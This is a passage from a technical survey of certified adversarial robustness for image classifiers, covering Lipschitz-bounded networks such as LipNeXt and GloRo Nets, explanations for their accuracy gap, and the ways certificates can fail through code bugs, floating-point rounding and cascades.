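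The recipe's scores without generated images come from Lai and colleagues and differ slightly from those in the recipe paper, which reports certified accuracies of 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 39.0% on CIFAR-100. The recipe's 26.2% on Tiny-ImageNet is lower than the score of the older and smaller LiResNet, so the training setup must have made a difference.

Small differences in the table mean little. An accuracy near 78% measured on 10,000 test images has a sampling error of about 0.4 points, so the recipe and BRONet are effectively tied on CIFAR-10 with generated images.

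The ordinary ResNeXt learned its features from 940 million outside images, and Hu and colleagues retrained only its last layer on each dataset. It therefore had far more data than the certified networks, though ordinary networks can do better. The best certified networks score about 1 point lower than this ResNeXt on CIFAR-10, 22 points lower on CIFAR-100 and 34 points lower on Tiny-ImageNet. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters classifies roughly 76% of images correctly, 19 points more than LipNeXt with two billion parameters.

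Randomized smoothing still certifies more images at most radii. The recipe paper compares its network with several smoothing methods on CIFAR-10. One of the strongest, from Carlini et al. (2022), uses a diffusion model to remove the added noise before classifying. The table cells give clean and certified accuracy.

| Radius | Smoothing with a denoiser (2022) | Recipe network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 91.2 / 79.3 | 87.0 / 69.5 |
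| 0.5 | 91.2 / 65.5 | 74.3 / 52.2 |
| 0.75 | 87.3 / 48.7 | 70.0 / 41.7 |
| 1.0 | 81.5 / 35.5 | 68.1 / 35.1 |

LipNeXt narrows the gap with smoothing but doesn't close it. Its certified accuracy is 55.8% at a radius of 108/255 (about 0.42), so it can be no higher at 0.5, where smoothing reaches 65.5%. Its clean accuracy is slightly higher than smoothing's. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues acknowledged in the LiResNet paper that higher certified accuracy had been reported for smoothing at the same radius.

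### How LipNeXt works

LipNeXt's hidden layers use square orthogonal matrices. Earlier networks recomputed such matrices from free parameters at every training step, for example with the Cayley transform. LipNeXt stores the orthogonal matrix itself, and its optimizer changes the matrix only by rotating it.

An ordinary gradient step subtracts a small matrix from the weights, which would destroy orthogonality. LipNeXt's optimizer first removes the part of the gradient that would stretch or shrink vectors. What remains corresponds to a skew-symmetric matrix A, one that changes sign when transposed. It then multiplies the weights by the matrix exponential

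exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …,

which is orthogonal for every skew-symmetric A. In two dimensions, if A has 0 on the diagonal and −0.03 and 0.03 off it, exp(A) is a rotation by 0.03 radians, or 1.7 degrees.

Computing the full series takes a lot of computation, but large networks are trained with small steps, for which the first few terms are enough. Stopping at A²/2 in the example lengthens vectors by about one part in ten million. Because such errors accumulate over many steps, the optimizer uses a singular value decomposition at the end of every epoch to replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

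A second technique steadies training by moving the weights, every few steps, halfway back to where they were at the last such return. The optimizer adds up the small matrices A since that return and applies half of their sum to the old weights. It doesn't average the old and new matrices because the average of two orthogonal matrices is usually not orthogonal. For example, averaging the identity matrix with a 90-degree rotation gives a matrix that shrinks every vector by 29%. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at 36/255 falls by 0.9 points without the correction at the end of each epoch, and by 0.8 points without the halfway return.

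To combine neighbouring pixels, LipNeXt uses shifts instead of convolutions. In each block, it does the following:

1. Add a learned value for each position in the image.
2. Multiply the channels at every pixel by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Move a sixteenth of the resulting channels one pixel up, and the same share down, left and right. Values that leave at one edge re-enter at the opposite edge.
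4. Multiply by the transpose of R, then by a second orthogonal matrix M, and add constants.
5. Replace three quarters of the channels with their absolute values.

Steps 2 to 4 preserve all distances because they only rotate, reflect, move or translate values. The matrix R makes each block shift a different mixture of channels. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 73.2% to 53.6% without any shifts, and to 67.4% when every channel is shifted. The second drop may occur because shifting every channel loses information about position.

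The activation in step 5 is closely related to MinMax. If we rotate a pair of values by 45 degrees, take the absolute value of the first coordinate and rotate back, the pair comes out sorted.

Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem. It states that a one-channel convolution with edges that wrap around preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single nonzero weight of 1 or −1, which makes it a shift. The printed proof has a gap, and the theorem fails when the kernel is as wide as the image. For example, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) preserves every distance on a row of three pixels whose ends wrap around.

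The theorem holds for images at least twice as wide as the kernel. To preserve distances, a kernel must be orthogonal to every shifted copy of itself. If it has two or more nonzero weights, some shift makes exactly one pair of them overlap, and the product of that pair isn't zero, so the kernel isn't orthogonal to that copy.

LipNeXt trains with the EMMA loss and otherwise follows the settings of the recipe paper. Each block has two square matrices, so 32 blocks with 4,096 channels have 2 × 32 × 4,096², or about 1.07 billion, weights. Widening the blocks to 5,792 channels doubles this number. On a machine with eight H100 GPUs, the 4,096-channel version takes 8.9 minutes per ImageNet epoch. BRONet has only 86 million parameters but takes 10.5 minutes, because its Fourier transforms need complex numbers, which current software handles inefficiently at low precision.

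The biggest improvement is on ImageNet at ε = 1, a radius more common in work on smoothing. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of the images and has a clean accuracy of 41.0%, compared with 14.2% and 18.8% for LiResNet. At 36/255, LipNeXt leads BRONet by 3.6 points when neither uses generated images, but by only 0.5 points when BRONet does.

### Comparisons that change one thing

The progress from LiResNet to LipNeXt doesn't explain why certified networks lose accuracy, because several things changed at each step. At ε = 1, for instance, LipNeXt kept the EMMA loss but used a new architecture and a new optimizer, and its largest version had about 40 times as many parameters as LiResNet.

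A few experiments change one thing and keep the rest fixed. Certified accuracy is at 36/255 unless the row gives another radius.

| Change | Network and data | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense layers orthogonal instead of regularized | Recipe, CIFAR-10 | 86.1 → 87.0 | 77.0 → 78.1 |
| Eight more dense layers | LiResNet, CIFAR-10 | – | 70.0 → 73.4 |
| Width from 1,024 to 2,048 | LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 81.5 → 85.0 | 71.2 → 73.2 |
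| Width from 1,024 to 4,096 | LipNeXt, 400 ImageNet classes, ε = 1 | 40.5 → 51.7 | 22.9 → 30.0 |
| Generated images added | LipNeXt (256 million parameters), CIFAR-10 | 85.0 → 88.2 | 73.2 → 79.2 |

### A loose bound

The controlled comparison described earlier, in which LiResNet and an ordinary residual network differed only in architecture, shows that a loose bound can lower certified accuracy by about six points.

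The better networks, though, differ little in accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained the recipe network on CIFAR-10 with seven kinds of dense layer, keeping everything else the same. Clean accuracy ranged from 85.1% to 87.0% and certified accuracy from 75.4% to 78.1%. Ordinary dense layers with a GloRo penalty on their norms did better than three of the layers that are 1-Lipschitz by construction. The exactly orthogonal layers did best, but those using the Cayley transform beat the penalty by only 0.2 points.

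LipNeXt is also evidence that a loose Lipschitz bound is not the main cause of the lost accuracy. The shifts, orthogonal matrices and absolute values in its blocks all preserve the length of a gradient, so the product of their Lipschitz constants is not an overestimate. LipNeXt still loses about 19 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet.

### Too little capacity

Hu and colleagues cite a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke that a robust network, which needs a smooth decision boundary, requires d times as many parameters as a non-smooth one, where d is the number of input values. If a non-smooth fit takes about one parameter per training image, a smooth fit to the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, takes around 150 million. For ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images of 224 × 224 pixels, the figure is about 190 billion, nearly 100 times the size of the largest LipNeXt. These figures are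 only a rough guide, because the theorem describes how the requirement grows and does not give an exact count.

For CIFAR-10, the direct evidence goes against this explanation. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained two 1-Lipschitz networks for 3,000 epochs without data augmentation (random changes to the training images), using a large offset in the loss. Both networks fitted the training set robustly. One, a plain network of dense layers, reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images even at radius 1. Both did much worse on test images at every radius.

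This contradicts what the field had assumed. Prach and Lampert (2023) had themselves written in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* that fitting the training data generally seemed harder for such networks than generalizing. The recipe paper likewise reports that LiResNet couldn't overfit CIFAR-10. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in training time and augmentation, since Prach and Lampert needed a great many epochs. They also point out that a network large enough for 50,000 images may be too small for a much larger dataset.

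LipNeXt's results fit this account. Without generated images, doubling its width on CIFAR-10 raised certified accuracy at 36/255 but lowered it at 108/255, from 45.9% to 43.3%. When Hu and colleagues enlarged the network further, clean accuracy kept rising while certified accuracy fell, which they attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. With generated images, increasing the network from 256 to 512 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 88.2% to 92.7% and improved certified accuracy at every radius.

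The recipe network shows a similar pattern. With generated images, its extra layers and orthogonal weights raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.0% to 75.6%. Without generated images, it reached 69.2%, compared with 66.9% for LiResNet, although those two figures come from different papers. Additional capacity seems to help on CIFAR-10 mostly when the network also has more training data.

On ImageNet, by contrast, capacity seems to be a limit. In the test on 400 classes, each doubling of LipNeXt's parameters through added width raised certified accuracy by 1.6 to 2.0 points and clean accuracy by 2.3 to 3.2 points. The gains showed no sign of shrinking at a billion parameters. Adding depth helped less, with an increase from 32 to 128 blocks raising certified accuracy only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

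### Too little data

Prach and Lampert tested the effect of dataset size by training on subsets of CIFAR-10, increasing the epochs in proportion as the subsets shrank to keep computation equal. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by about five points. More computation on the same data helped much less, and its benefit levelled off. With long enough training, a convolutional network and a plain dense one did about equally well, whereas convolutions help a great deal in ordinary classification.

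MNIST and CIFAR-100 gave curves of the same general shape. Certified accuracy starts near chance, rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the dataset size, and flattens as it approaches 100%. If the middle-range rate held, going from 62% to 90% would take between five and six doublings of the dataset, from 50,000 images to about 2.5 million. Because the curve flattens, the real number would be higher.

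Diffusion models can generate additional training images. Brau and colleagues report that Altstidl and co-workers (2024) found that certified accuracy kept rising with the number of generated images. For LipNeXt with 256 million parameters on CIFAR-10, generated images recover 3.2 points of clean accuracy and add 6.0, 9.2 and 11.6 points of certified accuracy at the three usual radii, with larger gains at larger radii.

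The recipe paper varied the mixture of real and generated images in each batch, keeping the network the same:

| Real to generated | CIFAR-10 certified | CIFAR-100 certified |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 69.2 | 39.0 |
| 1 : 1 | 76.5 | 48.5 |
| 1 : 2 | 77.1 | 49.2 |
| 1 : 3 | 78.1 | 50.1 |
| Generated only | 75.4 | 47.6 |

Training on generated images alone works better than training on real ones alone. Hu and colleagues think this is because generated images are easier to classify on average. They suggest that a Lipschitz-bounded network uses much of its capacity to memorize odd or borderline images, and that adding easy ones leaves more capacity for the rest. But the generated images also increased the amount of data, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of quantity from that of difficulty. Prach and Lampert used random subsets of real images, which are equally difficult on average,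 and showed that quantity matters by itself. The benefit of easier images remains a conjecture.

The generated images in the recipe paper also carry some information from outside the dataset, because Hu and colleagues filtered them with the ordinary ResNeXt, which was trained on 940 million other images. They discarded the 20% that this network scored as least likely to match their labels. Filtering added only 0.3 to 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 to 1.2 on CIFAR-100. LipNeXt uses the same filtered images.

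Some signs suggest that data alone will not be enough. Brau and colleagues cite a result by Bartoldson and co-workers, who reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 using 300 million generated images and adversarial training, which gives no certificates. Bartoldson's team extrapolated that reaching a plateau of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with just over 10²¹ for the 74%. They measured l∞ perturbations, so these numbers don't apply directly to l2 certificates.

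### Why robustness needs more data

Prach and Lampert constructed a problem in which accuracy is easy to learn but robustness is practically impossible. Every input has d values. The first d − 1 are each randomly 1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination of these values. The last value is a tiny number, δ or −δ, whose sign indicates the label.

A classifier that reads only the last value is always right, but a perturbation of size δ can set that value to zero. A robust classifier has to use the large values, which requires learning the rule. Since the rule is arbitrary, the labels of some combinations can't be used to predict the labels of others.

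For 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 23 values. The first 22 have about 4.2 million combinations, so the training set covers at most 1.2% of them. A robust classifier can do no better than chance on the rest, so its robust accuracy, averaged over all possible rules, is at most 50.6%, although a classifier that used the rule would be robust on every input.

Real images are far less arbitrary, but CIFAR-10 contains faint signals of this kind. Prach and Lampert found them by principal component analysis, which sorts the directions in the data by how much the images vary along them. They then trained on only some of the 3,072 directions.

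| Directions kept | Share of variance | Test accuracy of an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 | 72% | 43% |
| All but the first 512 | about 2% | about 85% |
| Last 1,024 | 0.02% | 39% |

An ordinary network can thus classify most test images from details that account for 2% of the variance. A 1-Lipschitz network can't amplify such faint details into a large margin. It can fit the training set using the strong directions, but they carry little information that generalizes. With the first 16 directions alone, it certified 97% of the training images.

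Prach and Lampert also tested removing only the intermediate directions, 17 to 512. An ordinary network still reached 86% test accuracy, but robust test accuracy was only 35%. This is the most direct evidence that clean accuracy suffers because a robust classifier must give up details that help an ordinary one and learn more from stronger features that are harder to generalize from.

### The choice of radius and temperature

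Part of the drop in accuracy comes from a choice built into the loss function. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, argue that 1-Lipschitz networks can represent any decision boundary. Given a two-class classifier, let the score at each input be its distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This score predicts the same classes as the original classifier, and it is 1-Lipschitz for the same reason as the distance function in the GloRo proof.

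Dividing all the logits of any trained, ordinary feed-forward classifier by its Lipschitz bound makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its clean accuracy, but its certified radii stay as tiny as before.

The constraint itself therefore doesn't have to cost clean accuracy. The cost appears when the loss demands a margin, because some images are too close to images of another class. Suppose that three images lie on a line at 0, 0.2 and 1, that the first belongs to class A and the others to class B, and that ε is 0.15. Two 1-Lipschitz scores, x − 0.1 and x − 0.6, put the boundary in different places:

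| Boundary | Correct | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | all three | only the image at 1 |
| 0.6 | the images at 0 and 1 | the images at 0 and 1 |

The first boundary has higher clean accuracy but lower certified accuracy than the second. A loss with a small ε favours the first boundary, while a loss that rewards wide margins favours the second.

This argument is about which functions exist, and training might still fail to find an accurate one. Prach and Lampert tested this with a single 1-Lipschitz architecture on CIFAR-10. It reached 93.2% clean accuracy with one loss, about as good as an ordinary convolutional network, and 61.7% certified accuracy with another. So a network can reach high clean accuracy with 1-Lipschitz layers and without batch normalization or max-pooling.

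Béthune and colleagues also varied the temperature of the loss and the share of CIFAR-10 used for training, from 2% to 100%, with the same architecture throughout. They prove that the training loss of a 1-Lipschitz classifier approaches its test loss as the dataset grows, but they give no rate, so their proof doesn't show how much data a particular margin requires. Prach and Lampert's results bear on that question.

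Clean accuracy is lower at larger radii. On CIFAR-10, the recipe network's clean accuracy falls from 87.0% in the result for a radius of 0.25 to 68.1% in the result for 1.0. On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt has a clean accuracy of 57.0% when trained for a radius of 36/255 and 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1. Hu and colleagues also changed other training settings between the two LipNeXt versions, so the radius may not account for all 16 points.

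## When the certificate is wrong or does not help

The certificate follows from a short inequality, but a bug or rounding error in the program that evaluates it can produce a false certificate. Even a correct certificate covers only small l2 changes to the input of one particular network.

### Flaws in the GloRo code

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes three ways Leino and colleagues' published code for GloRo Nets could issue false certificates.

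The first flaw is in power iteration, which divides a vector by its length in every round. The code adds 10⁻⁹ to the length to avoid dividing by zero. This makes no difference for layers with ordinary weights. But if a layer consists of a single weight of 10⁻⁵, multiplying by WᵀW gives a vector of length 10⁻¹⁰, and the divisor is eleven times too large. The vector shrinks from round to round, and the code returned a norm of 9.43 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁵, which makes every radius computed from that norm 6% too large.

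The error can be much larger than this. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy and rescaled its weights to trigger the flaw, without meaningfully changing what the network computes. The GloRo code then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at ε = 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, so the true robust accuracy was at most about 13%. A model's publisher could use this flaw to make the model look robust. The flaw can persist even after robust training that starts from such weights.

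The second flaw is that the code mishandles ties. When computing the bottom class's score, it should leave out only the predicted class, but it left out every class whose logit equals the highest, including any rival tied with the prediction. If all the logits are equal, no rival remains, so the bottom class scores minus infinity and the code certifies the input at every radius. Such an input lies on the decision boundary, so its true radius is zero. For example, with two logits 0.9x and −0.9x, the bottom class should score 1.8ε at x = 0, but the code gives it minus infinity. Tobler and colleagues found inputs of this kind for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST (small grey images of clothing).

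The third flaw comes from rounding. If a network's weights are around 10⁻³⁸, close to the smallest normal single-precision numbers, the computed Lipschitz bounds can round to zero, and the code then certifies everything.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what each routine guarantees, and the verifier checks a proof that the code does so. They made three main changes:

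- The program calculates with exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers.
- It bounds spectral norms with Gram iteration, which approaches them from above. Between rounds it cuts the matrix entries to 16 decimal places to keep the fractions short, measures the resulting error and adds it to the bound.
- It computes square roots with a method that always stays above the true value. To find √2, it starts at r = 2 and repeatedly averages r with 2/r, which gives 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422. The average of two positive numbers is never below the square root of their product, which here is √2.

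The proof guarantees that if the program certifies a vector of logits at ε, every input that produces those logits keeps its predicted class under any perturbation up to ε. The proof assumes a few standard facts about norms and covers only networks of dense layers with ReLU and no bias terms, which excludes the convolutional and MinMax networks with the best scores.

Bounding the norms took 17 minutes for an MNIST network, 20 minutes for a Fashion MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. This happens once per network, and certifying an output afterwards takes about 8 milliseconds. The certified accuracies were 95.40% on MNIST at ε = 0.3, 79.54% on Fashion MNIST at 0.25 and 35.95% on CIFAR-10 at 0.141. The CIFAR-10 figure is low mostly because the dense ReLU network had a clean accuracy of only 57.7%.

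On these three networks, the original GloRo code certified at most 0.3 percentage points more images than the verified program. Its flaws therefore matter mainly when someone has chosen the weights or inputs to exploit them, and they probably inflated the published GloRo scores very little. Tobler and colleagues consider the original code good enough for training but recommend a verified certifier for safety-critical use.

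### Rounding in the certifier

Rounding can make certificates wrong even in code without bugs. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for adversarial examples in the gap between the true radius and a computed radius that rounding had made slightly too large. For a linear classifier with two classes, the exact radius is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, so in exact arithmetic no such example exists. With rounding, the search succeeded more than half the time on random linear classifiers and up to 23% of the time on a linear classifier for MNIST. It also succeeded up to 15% of the time on a neural network certified by a different, more conservative method.

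These rates come from a lenient test, which can underestimate the size of the perturbation because it also computes that size in floating point. In a strict test, which used an upper bound on the true size, success rates were lower but still above zero.

Jin and colleagues recommend handling rounding error with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and rounds both outwards. The lower limit of the computed radius is then safe to use. Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius isn't reliable, because the rounding error depends on the data and the number of operations. Jin and colleagues could still find adversarial examples after reducing radii by 0.1.

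### Rounding in the network

Using exact fractions or intervals in the certifier does not remove rounding in the network itself. The verified program of Tobler and colleagues certifies a network that calculates with real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating point. Murray (2026) showed in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that this difference can make the program's certificates false.

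A network that rounds has no Lipschitz constant. Rounding to whole numbers, for example, sends 0.499 to 0 and 0.501 to 1, a slope of 500. The slope grows without limit as the two inputs approach 0.5 from either side, so no value of L is large enough.

Murray searched for pairs of inputs that the single-precision network classifies differently, even though the verified program certifies one of them at a radius that includes the other. He found such pairs for all three of Tobler and colleagues' networks, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found none. The problem therefore seems to matter little in practice for normally trained networks in single precision.

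Rounding error becomes serious if an attacker chooses the weights. In single precision, adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format cannot represent the sum. Murray altered the networks so that large numbers cancel in exact arithmetic but leave big rounding errors in practice. The altered MNIST network kept 98.33% accuracy, and the verified program certified 9,549 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another 8-bit image within that radius that the network classifies differently. Using the same search, Murray refuted 204 certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, which was 7.9% of those issued for that network.

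His remedy adds two error terms to the pairwise certificate. The computed margin over each rival must satisfy

computed margin − Kε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where K is the margin Lipschitz constant for the pair. E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the original image, and E₂ bounds it at every other input within ε. The proof starts from the computed margin at x and subtracts E₁ to get a lower limit on the exact margin there. Subtracting Kε extends this limit to every x′ in the ball, and subtracting E₂ turns it into a limit on the computed margin at x′.

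In the running example with logits 3.0, 1.2 and 0.5, the third class limits the certified radius to 2.5 / 2.8 ≈ 0.89. If both error terms were 0.08, the radius would fall to 2.34 / 2.8 ≈ 0.84.

Murray obtains the error terms by following the rounding error through the network. Each layer multiplies the incoming error by roughly its spectral norm and adds new error in proportion to the size of the values it handles. He also checks that no value becomes too large for the number format. These worst-case estimates can be much larger than the real errors. Before deployment, one can tighten them by running the same network in double precision and measuring how large its values are and how far the two versions differ.

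The table gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy under three assumptions, all in percent. EMNIST is a dataset of handwritten characters, used here with 62 classes.

| Data and radius | Clean | Ignoring the network's rounding | Worst-case errors | Errors tightened by measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.40 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 89.10 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
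| EMNIST, 0.3 | 83.07 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 57.74 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

CIFAR-10 loses the most because its images have an l2 norm of about 29, roughly 200 times the radius, which makes the possible rounding error large compared with Kε. The EMNIST network has the same architecture, but its images have norms only about 35 times the radius. In double precision, accounting for rounding removed no certificates.

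Murray also cut most of the running time. His program runs Gram iteration in double precision with a proven limit on the rounding error. This reduced the norm computation for the CIFAR-10 network from 19 hours to 19.5 seconds, though the faster run used a newer laptop. Each certificate then takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds. The program rejected every false certificate from his searches. He checked the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant, but the program is unverified Python code.

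### Low precision in LipNeXt

Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a relative rounding error of up to 0.4%. Training LiResNet on ImageNet in bfloat16 sometimes overflowed, so they kept that network in single precision. A certificate depends only on the final weights and the arithmetic used at test time, so training in low precision does not by itself invalidate it.

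If the network also runs in bfloat16 at test time, Murray's analysis cannot certify it. The analysis works only if the number of inputs to a layer times the relative rounding error is far below 1. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, this value is 16 in bfloat16 and about 0.0002 in single precision. The analysis certified nothing for Murray's own networks even in float16, which is eight times as precise. Many chips multiply in 16 bits but add up the products in single precision, which reduces the error. Murray leaves an analysis of this to future work.

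LipNeXt's certificate also assumes that its matrices are exactly orthogonal, but rounding their entries can push their norms slightly above 1. A 32-block network applies 96 such matrices. If each had a norm of 1.001, the product of the norms would be 1.10, and every radius would be 10% too large. The norms are easy to check after training, because ‖W‖² is at most 1 plus the Frobenius norm of WᵀW − I. Dividing the radii by the product of the resulting norm bounds, computed in double precision, would correct the error.

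### Forcing the network to abstain

A correct certificate rules out a change of class, but an attacker may settle for a refusal. A perturbation within ε can push an accepted image into the region where a GloRo Net outputs ⊥. Many such refusals can disable a system that has to act on every image or that sends each refusal to a person.

Certifying at twice the radius prevents this. A perturbation of size ε reduces the margin over each rival by at most εK. If every margin exceeds 2εK on the original image, every margin still exceeds εK after the perturbation, so the network still certifies the perturbed image at ε. In the running example, the certified radius is 0.89. At ε = 0.3, no perturbation within ε can make the network refuse, because 0.89 is more than 2ε = 0.6. At ε = 0.5, the network accepts the original image, but a perturbation within 0.5 might make it refuse.

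The difference in certified accuracy between ε and 2ε is the share of images that have a guarantee against a wrong answer but none against a forced refusal. For the best LipNeXt network on CIFAR-10, this share is about 13% between radii of 36/255 and 72/255. Training for the larger radius can narrow the difference but tends to lower clean accuracy.

*Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) describes how an attacker who can interfere with training can also plant backdoors that make certification fail whenever an image contains a certain trigger. In an MNIST experiment, the trigger lowered the share of certified images by up to 85 percentage points, while the network looked normal on other images. Certifying at twice the radius doesn't help if the trigger changes the image by more than ε.

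### Cascades

Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that a cascade of certified networks can issue false certificates even if every network's own certificates are true. A cascade is meant to certify more images than a single network can. It runs its networks on an image in a fixed order and returns the prediction and certificate of the first one that can certify its prediction.

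Suppose two networks classify numbers as high or low, with ε = 1. Network A has its boundary at 0 and network B at 3, and each certifies any number more than 1 from its boundary.

- At 0.9, network A cannot certify its answer. Network B certifies "low", so the cascade returns "low" as certified.
- At 1.1, network A certifies "high", so the cascade returns "high".

The two inputs are only 0.2 apart. Neither network changed its prediction, but the cascade changed which network it used.

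Mangal and colleagues attacked existing cascades for MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the worst cases, they found adversarial examples for 88% of the images that a cascade had classified correctly and certified, and they reduced a cascade's accuracy to 11% when its reported certified accuracy was 97%. The cascades' accuracy under attack was almost always below the certified accuracy of their best single network, so a cascade was usually less robust than that network alone.

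They propose a weighted vote instead. Voting can be sound because, in a simple majority vote, if more than half of the networks certify the same class at ε, those networks all keep predicting it within ε, and the class keeps its majority. Averaging the networks' logits also works, because the average is Lipschitz with a constant no larger than the average of the individual constants. The earlier fallback from a global to a local bound avoids the problem because both bounds certify the same network.

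### What the l2 ball leaves out

An l2 guarantee implies a guarantee in the l∞ norm, but with a much smaller radius. For a CIFAR-10 image, the l∞ radius is the l2 radius divided by √3,072 (about 55.4). An l2 radius of 36/255 therefore gives an l∞ radius of 0.0025, or 0.65 of a grey level. Since values in an 8-bit image change by at least one level, this l∞ guarantee covers no altered 8-bit image. Covering every change of one level per value would take an l2 radius of 55.4/255. Researchers studying l∞ robustness commonly allow changes of up to 8 levels per value, which would take an l2 radius of 1.74, about 12 times 36/255.

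Harmless noise can also fall outside the certified ball. Random noise with a standard deviation of one grey level has an l2 norm of about 55/255 on a CIFAR-10 image. The certificate doesn't cover this noise, even though it is far less likely to change a prediction than a worst-case perturbation of the same norm.

Many changes that preserve the meaning of an image are much larger than the radii used for certification. For example, when a vertical white stroke one pixel wide and 20 pixels high shifts sideways by one pixel on a black MNIST image, 20 pixels turn black and 20 turn white. This is an l2 change of √40, or about 6.3, which is four times the larger MNIST radius of 1.58. Brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 image by ten levels is a change about 15 times as large as the radius of 36/255. Rotations and changes of viewpoint usually move an image outside the certified ball too. The network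 may well classify all these images correctly, but the certificate does not cover them. For a short list of changes, such as one-pixel shifts in eight directions, one can run the network on each altered image.

### Whether certification is still worthwhile

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend this kind of certification against such objections in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* They describe resistance to small ℓp perturbations as a minimal requirement for using a model safely where security matters. They also point to growing evidence that local robustness has benefits beyond security.

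Robustness to small l2 changes is convincing as a minimal requirement, because an attacker who can alter a prediction by changing one colour value by 36 levels doesn't need rotations or shifts. But meeting this requirement may do little to stop an attacker who can make other changes. It also matters less where nobody is attacking, because adversarial perturbations rarely arise by chance unless they are large, as Brau and colleagues note. Certification is most useful when the application limits the l2 size of a change, and few image applications do.

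Mangal, Leino and colleagues also suggest there may be no fundamental trade-off between accuracy, robustness and certifiability. This agrees with the earlier result that a 1-Lipschitz network can represent any decision boundary. However, trained networks still lose accuracy.

The strongest argument for certification is that it ends the cycle in which a new attack breaks each new defence. If the proof applies to the network as it actually runs, no future attack within the stated radius can succeed. The false certificates of Tobler and colleagues, Murray and Mangal and colleagues don't contradict this, because in each case the program, the arithmetic or the combination of networks violated an assumption of the proof. Each of these failures has a repair that holds against every attack within the radius, whereas without a proof each new attack has to be dealt with separately. But so far the repairs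 for code and rounding cover only fairly small dense networks, not the large networks with the highest certified accuracy.
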